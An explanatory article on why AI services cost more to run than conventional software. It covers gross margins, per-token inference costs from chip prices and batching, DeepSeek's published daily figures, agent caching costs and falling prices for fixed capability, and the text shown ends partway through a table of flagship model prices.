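# Why AI services cost more to deliver than conventional software, and what that means for investors

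## How software earned high margins, and how investors measure them

An AI service, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, answers requests by running a large trained model on specialised chips. Conventional software, such as a word processor or a sales database, follows instructions that programmers wrote beforehand. Customers may hardly notice the difference, since they use both through a browser, often for a monthly price. Both kinds of company spend heavily to build their product, but a software company can then serve each further customer for very little, while an AI company pays for chip time and electricity whenever somebody uses its model. Investors had about two decades to get used to the economics of software, and many expected the same of AI. How wrong they were depends on the size of that running cost, which company pays it, and what one counts as a cost.

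### Fixed, average and marginal cost

Fixed costs stay the same however much a firm produces, while variable costs rise with output. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, calculated as the change in total cost divided by the change in output. OpenStax's textbook chapter *7.3 Costs in the Short Run* gives the example of a barber shop that pays $160 a day for space and equipment and $80 a day for each barber. Two barbers give 40 haircuts a day at a total cost of $320, or an average of $8 each. A third barber adds 20 haircuts for another $80, a marginal cost of $4 each. The sixth barber adds only four haircuts because the shop is crowded, so the marginal cost rises to $20.

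The barbershop's capacity grows in steps. One more haircut costs the owner almost nothing until every barber is busy, and then serving another customer means paying another wage. The textbook also describes an internet company that sells medical advice. It pays for the website, the writing and the computer space before the first visitor arrives. Its total cost then barely rises until a surge of visitors overwhelms the site and the company has to buy more computer space. Online businesses also add capacity in steps, but they can serve many more customers between one step and the next.

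### Why software is cheap to copy

In *Information Rules*, the classic account of such businesses, the economists Shapiro and Varian (1999) write that information, meaning anything that can be stored as digital bits, is "costly to produce but cheap to reproduce". Nearly all the expense lies in the first copy, and this cost is sunk, meaning that the producer cannot recover it. Each further copy costs about the same small amount, and there is no natural limit on how many the producer can make. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, Varian notes that textbooks often assume fixed costs with zero marginal cost, although physical goods rarely fit because nearly every production process runs into a capacity limit. For information goods, he calls this cost structure the "baseline case". He gives computer chips as a physical product that comes close, since a factory costs several billion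 dollars and one more chip costs a few dollars.

Software's high margins depend on keeping prices up as well as on cheap copying. If two firms sold the same program, each could gain customers by undercutting the other, and the price would fall towards the cost of a copy. Software companies have kept their prices up because customers find it hard to leave and rivals find it hard to enter. Varian cites one study in which installing a company-wide planning system, with the new infrastructure, consultants and retraining, cost eleven times the price of the software, so a customer who has already paid for all that does not switch for a small discount.

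Bundling can also raise margins. In Varian's example, one customer would pay $120 for a word processor and $100 for a spreadsheet, and another would pay the reverse. Selling the programs separately at $100 each brings in $400, while selling them as a pair for $220 brings in $440, and including the second program costs the seller almost nothing. When Sun Microsystems began competing with Microsoft Office, it gave away its own office suite. Software margins therefore had two sources, a low cost of supply and a hold on the customer, and an AI company may lack either one.

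### Cost of revenue, gross margin and operating margin

Company accounts show what a company spent over a quarter or a year, sorted by purpose, but not its marginal cost. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains the sorting in its *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007). Cost of revenue, also called cost of sales or cost of goods sold, comes first. It is what the company spent to produce the goods or services it sold in the period. Operating expenses come next and include administration, marketing, research on new products and other spending that the company cannot tie directly to what it sold. The SEC's *What is an income statement?* shows these steps in a small example, and the percentages are calculated from its figures.

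| Line | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $835,000 | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | $250,000 | 30% |
| Gross profit | $585,000 | 70% |
| Operating expenses | $210,000 | 25% |
| Operating profit | $375,000 | 45% |

Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 70%. Operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, here 45%. (The SEC also uses "gross margin" for the dollar sum, but investors nearly always mean the percentage.)

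Investors pay close attention to gross margin because it caps the operating margin that a company can reach. Operating margin equals gross margin minus operating expenses as a share of revenue. That share tends to shrink as a company grows, since a company with ten times the customers does not need ten times the engineers. If the company in the table doubled its sales and held its operating expenses at $210,000, its operating margin would rise from 45% to 57%. With further growth it would approach 70% but never exceed it. At a gross margin of 40%, the same company would keep only $124,000 of its $835,000, or 15%, and its operating margin could never exceed 40%. A young company that loses money can therefore still look valuable if its gross margin is high, because the losses come from operating expenses that will shrink as a share of revenue. In *Gross Margin is a BS Metric*, the venture capital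 firm Bain Capital Ventures explains investors' focus on gross margin in the same way: operating expenses fall as a share of revenue while gross margin "more or less stays the same". The firm disputes that gross margin stays the same for AI products, whose computing costs have been falling. If gross margin changes, the cap on operating margin changes with it.

### What subscription software pays to serve a customer

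When software came on disks, the vendor paid for the disk and the shipping, and the buyer paid for the machines that ran the program. Subscription software runs on machines the vendor pays for, and customers reach it over the internet. Casado and Bornstein (2020), two investors at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, point out in *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)* that most software companies now pay large monthly bills to cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, and that the bills are larger for software that needs more computing. Vendors also pay for support staff, for helping customers set up the product and for card fees on each payment. The marginal cost of a subscriber is low but above zero.

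The file-storage company Dropbox had a gross margin of 80.1% in 2025, down from 82.5% the year before. Its revenue averaged about $139 per paying user, so its cost of revenue was roughly $28 per paying user for the year. One more subscriber probably adds less than this average, because much of the equipment is already in place. Dropbox also changed its estimate of how long some of its servers last, effective January 2024. A company spreads the price of a machine over its expected life as a yearly charge called depreciation, so a longer expected life lowers the yearly charge and raises reported profit.

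Companies differ in what they count as cost of revenue. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, includes the hosting of its customer platform but puts the fees on customers' card payments under general and administrative expenses, although those fees rise with every payment. While it was building a new data centre in 2024, it booked hosting costs there as research and development, and after the launch in 2025 it counted the cost of running the customer platform there as cost of revenue. In 2025 HubSpot spent 29% of its revenue on research and development, 44% on sales and marketing, and 10% on general and administrative expenses. A company that spends 83% of its revenue on these three categories needs a gross margin of at least 83% to break even, so its cost of revenue can be no more than 17% of revenue.

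Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at NYU's Stern School of Business, publishes average margins for listed companies. His *Margins by Sector (US)* (2026) lists a gross margin of 71.7% for 309 system and application software firms, against 34.4% for all 4,822 US companies outside finance. Their operating margins are 33% and 13%. Another 29 companies he classes as internet software have a gross margin of 62.6% but an operating margin below 4%, so a good gross margin makes high profits possible but does not guarantee them. Casado and Bornstein write that gross margins are usually 60% to 80% or more for software companies and 30% to 50% for services firms, which must hire people for each new project. Bain Capital Ventures expects more than 80% from the best subscription companies. The "software-like margin" that investors hoped to find in AI companies is therefore somewhere between 70% and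 80%.

### What changes when the product is an AI model

Language models read and write text in units called tokens, often parts of words, and model developers usually charge by the token. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic first trains the model by adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous body of data. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, the use of specialised chips and data centres, whether owned or rented. Training resembles the first copy in *Information Rules* because the developer pays for it once per model, before selling anything, and can recover the cost only through sales. In 2020 Casado and Bornstein wrote that training one model could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the market for inference, gives a range of $1 million to $400 million.

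AI services stop resembling conventional software after the first copy, because a software company supplies every customer with the same program while an AI provider must compute every answer anew. Conventional software also does some computing for each user, but much less. As Casado and Bornstein explain, a model carries out a long series of matrix multiplications where an ordinary program might only look up a record in a database. Providers can avoid part of the work, for instance by storing what the model has already computed for a passage that many requests share, but they still have to generate each reply. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the marginal cost of a token depends on chip time, memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can fetch data) and energy. It falls as providers fill their chips and group requests together, but providers cannot serve more requests once they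 run out of chips. The copies Shapiro and Varian described had no such limit. AI providers are closer to the barber shop, because they can serve another request for little more than the price of electricity only while they have a spare chip. The share of chip capacity that does paid work, called utilisation, therefore has a large effect on the cost of a token.

Use also varies far more than a flat price allows for. The venture capital firm Canaan gives the hypothetical example of an AI product priced at $100 a month, where one customer's requests cost $5 in inference and another's cost $65. Counting only inference, the seller's margin is 95% on the first customer and 35% on the second. A heavy user of ordinary software costs little more to serve than a light one, so vendors could charge per seat. AI companies have started to meter use instead. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta,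 2026) examined the public price pages of the 50 companies on the Forbes AI 50 list in September 2026. Of the 29 products with public pricing, 16 were subscriptions with a cap on use. Another 23 products had no public pricing, so the share across the whole list could be quite different.

Because developers spend compute on both training and inference, two other measures have come into use alongside gross margin. Inference margin is the share of revenue left after the compute cost of serving customers, excluding training. The revenue-to-compute ratio, which Anthropic calls compute efficiency, is revenue divided by all compute spending, including training. A developer with $100 of revenue might spend $40 on compute for its customers, $10 on support and payment fees, and $60 on training. Its inference margin is 60%. Its gross margin is 50% if it books training as research, much as HubSpot did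 with its unfinished data centre. Its revenue-to-compute ratio is 1, and it has lost $10 before paying its researchers. An investor who saw only the 60% inference margin would not know about that loss.

### Three layers of companies

The money that a customer pays for an AI product usually passes through several companies. Data-centre owners, chiefly the large cloud companies, buy chips from designers such as Nvidia and rent out computing power. Model developers rent or own that computing power, train models on it and sell access to them. Application companies build products on top, such as a tool for lawyers or a customer-service agent, and often buy the model's answers from a developer, so each layer's revenue is a cost to the next. Bain Capital Ventures says that AI application companies pay for hosting and support, as any software company does, plus inference, which costs roughly one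 to three times their hosting bill. Canaan calls this a "compute tax", which the application company pays to a supplier that may also be its largest competitor.

Suppose a customer pays an application company $100. The application company pays $40 of that to a model developer, which pays a cloud company $20 for compute. If there are no other costs, the application company has a gross margin of 60% and the developer has one of 50%. If competition then forces the developer to halve its price, the application company's margin rises to 80% and the developer's falls to zero, even though the compute costs the same as before. A high margin at one company can therefore reflect a low margin at its supplier, and a fall in token prices does not show that tokens have become cheaper to produce.

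Chips follow the same pattern. Making one more costs little, as Varian noted, but the price a cloud company pays also covers the factory, the design work and the seller's profit. According to NYU Stern, the 66 listed US semiconductor companies have a gross margin of 59%, closer to software's than to the wider economy's 34%.

The layers also overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and compete with their own customers through ChatGPT and Claude, so Gupta had to enter each company twice. Google designs chips, rents out compute, trains models and sells applications. A company that supplies its own compute pays no market price for it, so the gross margin of its AI products depends partly on how it divides the cost of its chips among its businesses.

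## Engineering estimates: what it costs to produce a token

An outsider can estimate what a token costs to produce without seeing any company's accounts, by dividing the hourly price of a chip by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. Chip prices are fairly easy to find, but output is harder to estimate because the same chip running the same model can produce thirty times as many tokens in one setting as in another. This difference comes from how chips handle requests.

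### One request, step by step

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion of them, which fill 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. To produce one token, a chip has to read the parameters from its memory and then multiply and add them with numbers that represent the text so far. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models both steps. A chip can do them at the same time, so the slower step determines how long a token takes. Nvidia's H100, the chip in most of the paper's examples, reads 3.3 terabytes a second from memory and performs about a thousand trillion operations a second. Reading Llama's parameters therefore takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, takes 0.016 milliseconds. If the chip served one user at a time, its arithmetic units would be idle almost all the time.

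The chip first processes the prompt, a stage engineers call prefill. Because the whole prompt is available from the beginning, the chip can fetch the parameters once and apply them to thousands of tokens together, which keeps its processors busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again every time. Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill, and memory speed limits decode. Erdil estimates that a chip uses about 17% of its arithmetic capacity when writing answers with Llama 3 70B, a larger model in the same family, and perhaps 50% or more when processing prompts. An input token should then cost about a third as much as an output token, which Erdil finds in line with OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

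For each token it processes, the chip also computes a set of numbers that it will use for all later tokens. It stores them in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. In Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, each token adds about 360 kilobytes to the cache, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills 36 gigabytes. The chip has to read the whole cache for every token it writes.

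Providers get around slow memory by serving many users in one batch. The chip fetches the parameters once and uses them to write the next token in each of, say, a hundred conversations, so that each conversation bears a hundredth of the cost of fetching. The saving runs out when the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching. In Erdil's simplest model this happens at a batch size of

b* = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

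where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the operations the chip performs per second and B the bytes it reads from memory per second. For an H100 and two-byte parameters, b* is about 300 conversations. An H100 at $2 an hour that served Llama 3 8B to a single user would cost $2.69 per million tokens. With 300 users it would cost less than one cent. Real services cost more than that, partly because their chips also have to read caches and pass data to each other.

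A larger batch doesn't lower the cost per token of reading caches, because each conversation has its own cache. When Mistral Large 2 handles 100,000-token conversations, the chips spend more time reading caches than fetching parameters once a batch holds more than seven conversations. Erdil calculates that reading the caches alone would cost $6.06 per million output tokens on H100s at $2 an hour. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which cuts that cost to roughly a sixth.

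### Why faster answers cost more

Outside the simplest case, a bigger batch slows the response for every user in it, because the chips have to read more caches and exchange more data before producing the next token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which reports benchmarks of AI chips, compares a large batch to a bus, which is cheap per passenger but slow because of the shared stops, and a small batch to a race car. In one configuration, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second, so users got their answers about ten times faster but each token took about thirty times as much chip time.

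SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* shows the same pattern for a Chinese open model. On Nvidia's GB200 system, a million tokens cost $0.058 with about 1,200 requests running at once, $0.334 with 167 and $0.705 with 27.

Large models have a further problem with speed because they do not fit on one chip. Llama 3 70B needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 holds 80. The provider splits the model over several chips, which also speeds up fetching parameters because each chip fetches only its share. But the chips have to exchange results about four times per layer, and on Erdil's figures each exchange takes around 10 microseconds or more, however little data it carries. In a model with 80 layers, that adds some 3 milliseconds to each token, during which the chips do no useful arithmetic. Adding chips lengthens these exchanges, so beyond some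 number the answers get slower again. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 24 chips, giving each user 189 tokens a second. The arrangement Erdil considers the best value uses seven chips and gives each user 107 tokens a second.

Developers now sell "fast modes" at premium prices, and SemiAnalysis thinks these may earn higher gross margins than ordinary service. TileRT, a program designed for fast service, reached 340 tokens a second on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, but only for one user at a time. SemiAnalysis estimates that a large cloud company pays $1.73 an hour to own and run a B200, or $13.84 for the server. Running without pause, the server would generate 1.2 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $11 per million output tokens.

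### The cost formula

The cost of a token follows from the chip's hourly price and its output:

cost per million tokens = hourly chip price × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation)

A chip that costs $2 an hour and makes 1,000 tokens a second produces 3.6 million tokens an hour if it is always busy, at a cost of $0.56 per million. At 40% utilisation it produces 1.44 million for the same $2, and the cost rises to $1.39 per million. *Humains-Junior*, a 2025 paper about a small language model, gives an example near the expensive end, in which a rented chip at $3.67 an hour handles one request at a time at 45 tokens a second and 65% utilisation. That works out at about $35 per million tokens. Batches of 8 to 16 requests bring the cost down to about $2 per million.

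The H100 is the easiest chip to price with 2026 figures, because several organisations track it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual rentals from specialised AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives a cost of $1.17 an hour for a large cloud company that owns its H100s.

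For speed, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 96 H100s running DeepSeek's model. LMSYS, a research group that works on software for serving models, gave prefill and decode to separate servers of eight chips. Each server processed 52,300 input tokens a second or wrote 22,300 output tokens a second, which is about 6,500 or 2,800 per chip. The formula then gives these costs per million tokens:

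| Price of an H100-hour | Input, always busy | Output, always busy | Output, 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.17 (owner's cost, July 2026) | $0.05 | $0.12 | $0.29 |
| $2.00 (common assumption in cost models) | $0.08 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| $2.74 (actual rentals, October 2026) | $0.12 | $0.27 | $0.68 |
| $3.53 (advertised rate, October 2026) | $0.15 | $0.35 | $0.88 |

The most expensive output token in the table costs seven times as much as the cheapest, although the chip, the model and the software are the same. Part of the difference is the cloud company's margin. Even the figure for a company that owns the chip depends on assumptions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) adds up depreciation, electricity and maintenance, and estimates the hourly cost of a similar chip, the A800, at $0.79, with a range of $0.51 to $0.99.

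Rents also move with demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40% after a surge in the use of open models and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Rents have risen more for newer chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks advertised prices at 75 providers, found that the median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Newer chips produce more tokens an hour, so their higher rent doesn't necessarily make each token more expensive. But a developer that rents a chip for $5.45 an hour is at a large disadvantage to a cloud giant that owns the same chip for about $2 an hour.

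Better software lowers the cost of a token. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, raised its output on DeepSeek's model from about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens a second for each H200 chip, which cuts the cost of a token by about a third on the same hardware. SemiAnalysis tracks such gains weekly. In November 2026, its *Agentic inference costs* listed the Chinese model GLM on B200 chips at $0.029 per million tokens, 53% less than at the beginning of October, so an engineering estimate can be out of date within two months.

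### Idle chips and full chips

The electricity for one more answer costs very little when a chip is idle. *Humains-Junior* spreads a chip's $10,000 price over two years, or $0.57 an hour, and adds $0.15 an hour for power. At 1,000 tokens a second, the power costs 4 cents per million tokens. The extra cost is lower than that, because an idle chip also draws some power. A provider that rents its chips by the hour pays nothing extra.

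Once the chips are full, the provider has to add enough chips, often several, to hold another whole copy of the model. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for companies that run their own AI systems, calculates the number of chips by multiplying the chips needed to hold one copy in memory by the copies needed to meet demand. Suppose one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model runs on two chips at $2 an hour each and generates 2,000 tokens a second. At full load, it costs $0.56 per million tokens. If demand rises to 2,200 tokens a second, the provider needs a second copy, and the cost doubles from $4 to $8 an hour. The average cost rises to $1.01 per million tokens, and the extra 200 tokens a second cost $5.56 per million.

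These steps matter most to small operators. One more server adds little to the total cost of a provider that has hundreds, so when the provider is busy its marginal cost stays close to the full-load average, $0.56 in this example. Small operators also struggle to fill their batches. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the cost per token fell 2.6-fold as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. The paper's own measurements start from lighter loads, where the cost falls most steeply. A company that runs its own model for a few dozen employees may therefore pay far more per token than one that buys from a busy provider, even though the provider's price includes a profit.

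A provider with idle chips gains from any sale above a few cents per million tokens, which helps explain off-peak discounts and makes price wars a risk when capacity is plentiful. Software sellers always have this incentive to cut prices, but AI providers have it only while they have spare chips. When the chips are full, serving a low-paying customer means turning away or slowing down a higher-paying one, or taking chips from research. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that demand may soon exceed the supply of chips, particularly for agents that work with long texts, and that access to the best models would then become more expensive. The price of a token would then depend more on what the highest bidder pays and less on the cost of producing it.

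### Predicting the cost from the hardware

A provider can measure the speed used in the formula, but an outsider often cannot. Erdil predicts it from the published specifications of the chip and the AI model. The calculation assumes that chips reach 70% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 75% of their advertised memory speed, and it adds up the time spent fetching data from memory, doing arithmetic and exchanging data between chips. It also assumes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass, and that the large model accepts 80% of the drafts.

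The model then has to choose between slow, cheap service and fast, expensive service. Erdil lets the value of a token to the customer rise with the third or fourth power of its speed, because this best fits the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024. With H100s at $2 an hour, the results are:

| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Chips per copy | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
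| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 7 | $0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 | 23 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 54 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 8 | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | 100 | $4.53 |

The GPT-4 row is the least certain because it depends on a 2023 report by outside analysts about the model's design. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, but cost still depends strongly on the provider's choices. In another of Erdil's comparisons, storing each parameter of Llama 3 70B in one byte instead of two lowers the cost from $0.70 to $0.37 per million tokens, and using half a byte lowers it to $0.23, at some risk to quality. Using fewer bytes also gives users faster answers.

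Larger providers can also produce tokens at a lower cost. DeepSeek's model sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, called experts. A provider with enough traffic can spread the experts over many servers, so that each chip holds only a few and has plenty of tokens for each. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), a similar calculation by a German AI company, finds that output per server rises with the number of servers. This economy of scale is weaker in conventional software, and it favours the largest providers.

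Erdil's model assumes there are always enough requests to fill the batches. In an earlier, simpler version, providers of open models seemed to charge less than twice the rental cost of their chips, a gross margin under 50% before any other expense. Anybody can serve an open model, so competition probably holds those margins down. A developer whose model nobody else can offer may charge a much higher markup on the same cost.

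### One day at DeepSeek

Unusually for a model developer, DeepSeek has published figures for an actual day of operation. Its GitHub post from the start of March 2025 covers the 24 hours to noon, Beijing time, on 28 February. According to the text reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models used an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives 226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072 for the day.

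In that time, The Decoder reported, the models processed 608 billion input tokens and wrote 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek could skip the prefill for 56.3% of the input because it still had the key-value cache from an earlier request. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives R1's list prices per million tokens as $0.14 for cached input, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. At those prices, the cached input would bring in about $48,000, the other input $146,000 and the output $368,000, which adds up to DeepSeek's own total of $562,027.

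DeepSeek's theoretical profit was 545% of cost, or 84.5% of revenue, which is a higher margin than most software companies earn. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports that the company described its actual revenue as "substantially lower" because V3 costs customers much less than R1, the website and the app are free, and there are discounts at night. DeepSeek did not publish its actual revenue, so outsiders cannot calculate the real margin. It would have covered its chip rent by collecting 15.5% of the theoretical revenue, and reached a 50% inference margin by collecting 31%.

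The cost estimate is better supported than the revenue estimate, because other estimates exist for the same kind of model at the same chip price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek's total cost divided by its output tokens is $0.52 per million. The formula gives the same figure for a chip that writes 1,072 tokens a second, so the round numbers in the worked example are close to a real case. The LMSYS test implies $0.20 for writing alone, and about $0.33 after adding the cost of prefill for as many uncached input tokens as DeepSeek had to process. Much of the remaining gap is probably because a test can keep its chips full constantly, while a public service cannot. Erdil's estimate of $1.10 is higher because it assumes that each user receives 116 tokens a second. Even at the same chip price, reasonable estimates for one model differ more than fivefold, mostly because they assume different answer speeds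 and different levels of chip use.

### From the cost of a token to the cost of a task

Customers pay by the token but want finished work, and the number of tokens a piece of work takes varies widely. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and these are billed as output. At R1's list price, a 500-token answer costs about a tenth of a cent. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer costs 1.2 cents, eleven times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that the customer pays for this extra computing on every use, but that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

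Agents also change the cost because they carry out a task through many calls to a model. A coding agent reads a file, runs a command and looks at the result, and each step is a new call. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that each call's input contains the previous call's input and output. Without caching, the chip would have to process the entire history again at every step.

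*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) covers about 4,300 recorded sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, between September 2025 and June 2026. The average developer request led to 8.8 calls to the model. The median call reused about 119,000 tokens of history, added 875 new ones and produced 214 tokens of output. At Anthropic's and OpenAI's published prices, a developer request cost $1.01 on average, but half cost $0.33 or less.

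Output tokens, the most expensive kind, made up only 11.2% of that spending. Re-reading the cached history made up 59.5%, although Anthropic and OpenAI charge about a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens. At $5 per million for new input, a typical price for Anthropic's Opus models, the 119,000 cached tokens of a median call cost about 6 cents and the 875 new ones cost less than half a cent. If customers had paid the full input price for their history, the total bill would have been about six times as high.

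Caches cost money to keep because they take up memory that other users could fill, so providers delete them after a while. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of the input came from a cache, and that most of the misses happened while a person was reading, thinking or typing. Because of those misses, the models had to process 3.8 times as many tokens as the new text alone would have required. Providers therefore have to weigh the cost of holding unused memory against the cost of repeating computation, and a customer's pause can make a task more expensive.

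Agents also make the cost of an average token look very low. On B200 chips serving each user 100 tokens a second, Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, costs $0.007 per million tokens in SemiAnalysis's test with real agent sessions and $0.044 in its test with fixed prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. The agent sessions are cheaper per token because nearly all their tokens come from a cache, but they are not cheaper per task because each call uses many more tokens. SemiAnalysis's *AgentX v1.0 methodology* gives the median call as 142,000 input tokens, far more than most people type into a chatbot, and 444 output tokens.

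At $0.007 per million, such a call would cost its provider about a tenth of a cent, while the average call in the Zhu study cost the customer 11 cents. That hundredfold difference should not be read as Anthropic's or OpenAI's margin, because their models may be much larger than Qwen3.5 and the SemiAnalysis figure assumes a provider that owns its chips and keeps them busy. But the comparison suggests that the computing behind an agent's call can be cheap, and that the application company's bill depends at least as much on the price the model developer sets for cached tokens as on the cost of computing.

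### What the estimates leave out

Most of these calculations assume that every token is sold at list price and that the chip is hardly ever idle. Free users add costs but no revenue, and a chatbot may have many more of them than paying users. Large customers also usually negotiate discounts. If half of DeepSeek's tokens had gone to free users and the other half had sold at an average of half the R1 price, revenue would have been $140,500 against the same $87,072 of chip rent, and the margin would have fallen from 84.5% to 38%.

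Idle capacity is easy to overlook when a company can use it for something else. DeepSeek counted an average of 226.75 servers in its costs and moved the rest to research and training at night. If it had paid for all 278 servers all day, the bill would have been $106,752 and the theoretical margin 81%. The difference is small only because DeepSeek's demand stayed fairly high at night and its researchers could use the spare chips. An application company that rents enough chips for a busy working day and has no models to train would pay in full for the chips that sit idle in its quiet hours. Every provider also needs some chips in reserve in case a server fails or demand jumps.

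The $87,072 also excludes the staff needed to write the serving software, watch the servers and answer customers. Fifty engineers at a hypothetical $300,000 a year each would cost $41,000 a day, almost half as much as DeepSeek's chips.

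## Price records: cheaper tokens and growing use

Model developers publish what they charge for a token but not what it costs them. The price of any given level of ability has been falling very fast, yet the best models in late 2026 are priced higher per token than their predecessors were a year earlier. Companies selling last year's level of ability therefore face a different market from those selling this year's.

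### The price of the same ability over time

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The group took five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, and worked out the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on each at different dates over three years. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI's cheapest line, matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

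Epoch AI fixes the score because developers keep replacing their models. If a developer replaces a model that costs $10 per million tokens with a far better one at the same price, the token price has not changed, but customers who need only the old quality can probably get it from a smaller, cheaper model. A fixed score captures that saving. It also captures savings from using fewer tokens, because the cost of a question is the token price times the number of tokens used to answer it. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of earlier Epoch AI work, the tokens needed for one score on the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath fell from 43 million to 5 million in eight months.

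Roodman and Bye report declines of 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The decline is fastest when an ability is new, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that a company that reaches a new level can charge a premium briefly, until competitors catch up. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the cost of a given FrontierMath result hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

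Louis Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall by a different method. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices and estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores. The index comes from a regression:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β is the extra price that buyers pay for extra capability, and the month effects show how the price of constant capability changes. This price fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. List prices of individual models fell only 7% a year after launch. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of the decline came in just two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1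 and the smallest versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu's result depends on which benchmarks are used. Six of the benchmarks that link older and newer models show signs that some developers had trained on the questions, which would make newer models look better than they are. Without these six, the estimated fall in prices is 29% a year, and the interval includes zero.

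Zhu's 40% annual fall is less than twofold, far short of Epoch AI's 13-fold. Part of the gap arises because Zhu's index covers the whole range of models, while Epoch AI follows only the cheapest way to reach a given score. But even the lowest price among models in the top quarter of capability fell only 57% a year in Zhu's data. More of the gap probably arises because newer models need fewer tokens, which a price per token doesn't capture. Zhu also tried to build an index of price per completed task, but had only one measurement of each model's token use, and the data could not show whether the price per task rose or fell. That index therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Epoch AI's figure.

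Other work supports the faster estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and three co-authors, found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026), a company blog post based on measured costs per task, estimates a fall of about 30-fold in the latest year. However, customers save this much only if they keep the same task and move to the cheapest adequate model every few months.

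### What the best model costs

Many customers want the best model available, and its price has gone up. The table gives list prices per million input and output tokens.

| Product | Earlier model | Late-2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flagship | GPT-5 (August 2025): $1.25 / $10 | GPT-6 Astra: $10 / $50 |
| Anthropic's top model | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025): $5 / $25 | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 |
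| Anthropic's Opus line | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025): $5 / $25 | Claude Opus 5: $5 / $25 |
| OpenAI's middle tier | GPT-5.6 Sol (mid-2026): $4 / $20 | GPT-6 Sol: $2 / $10 |
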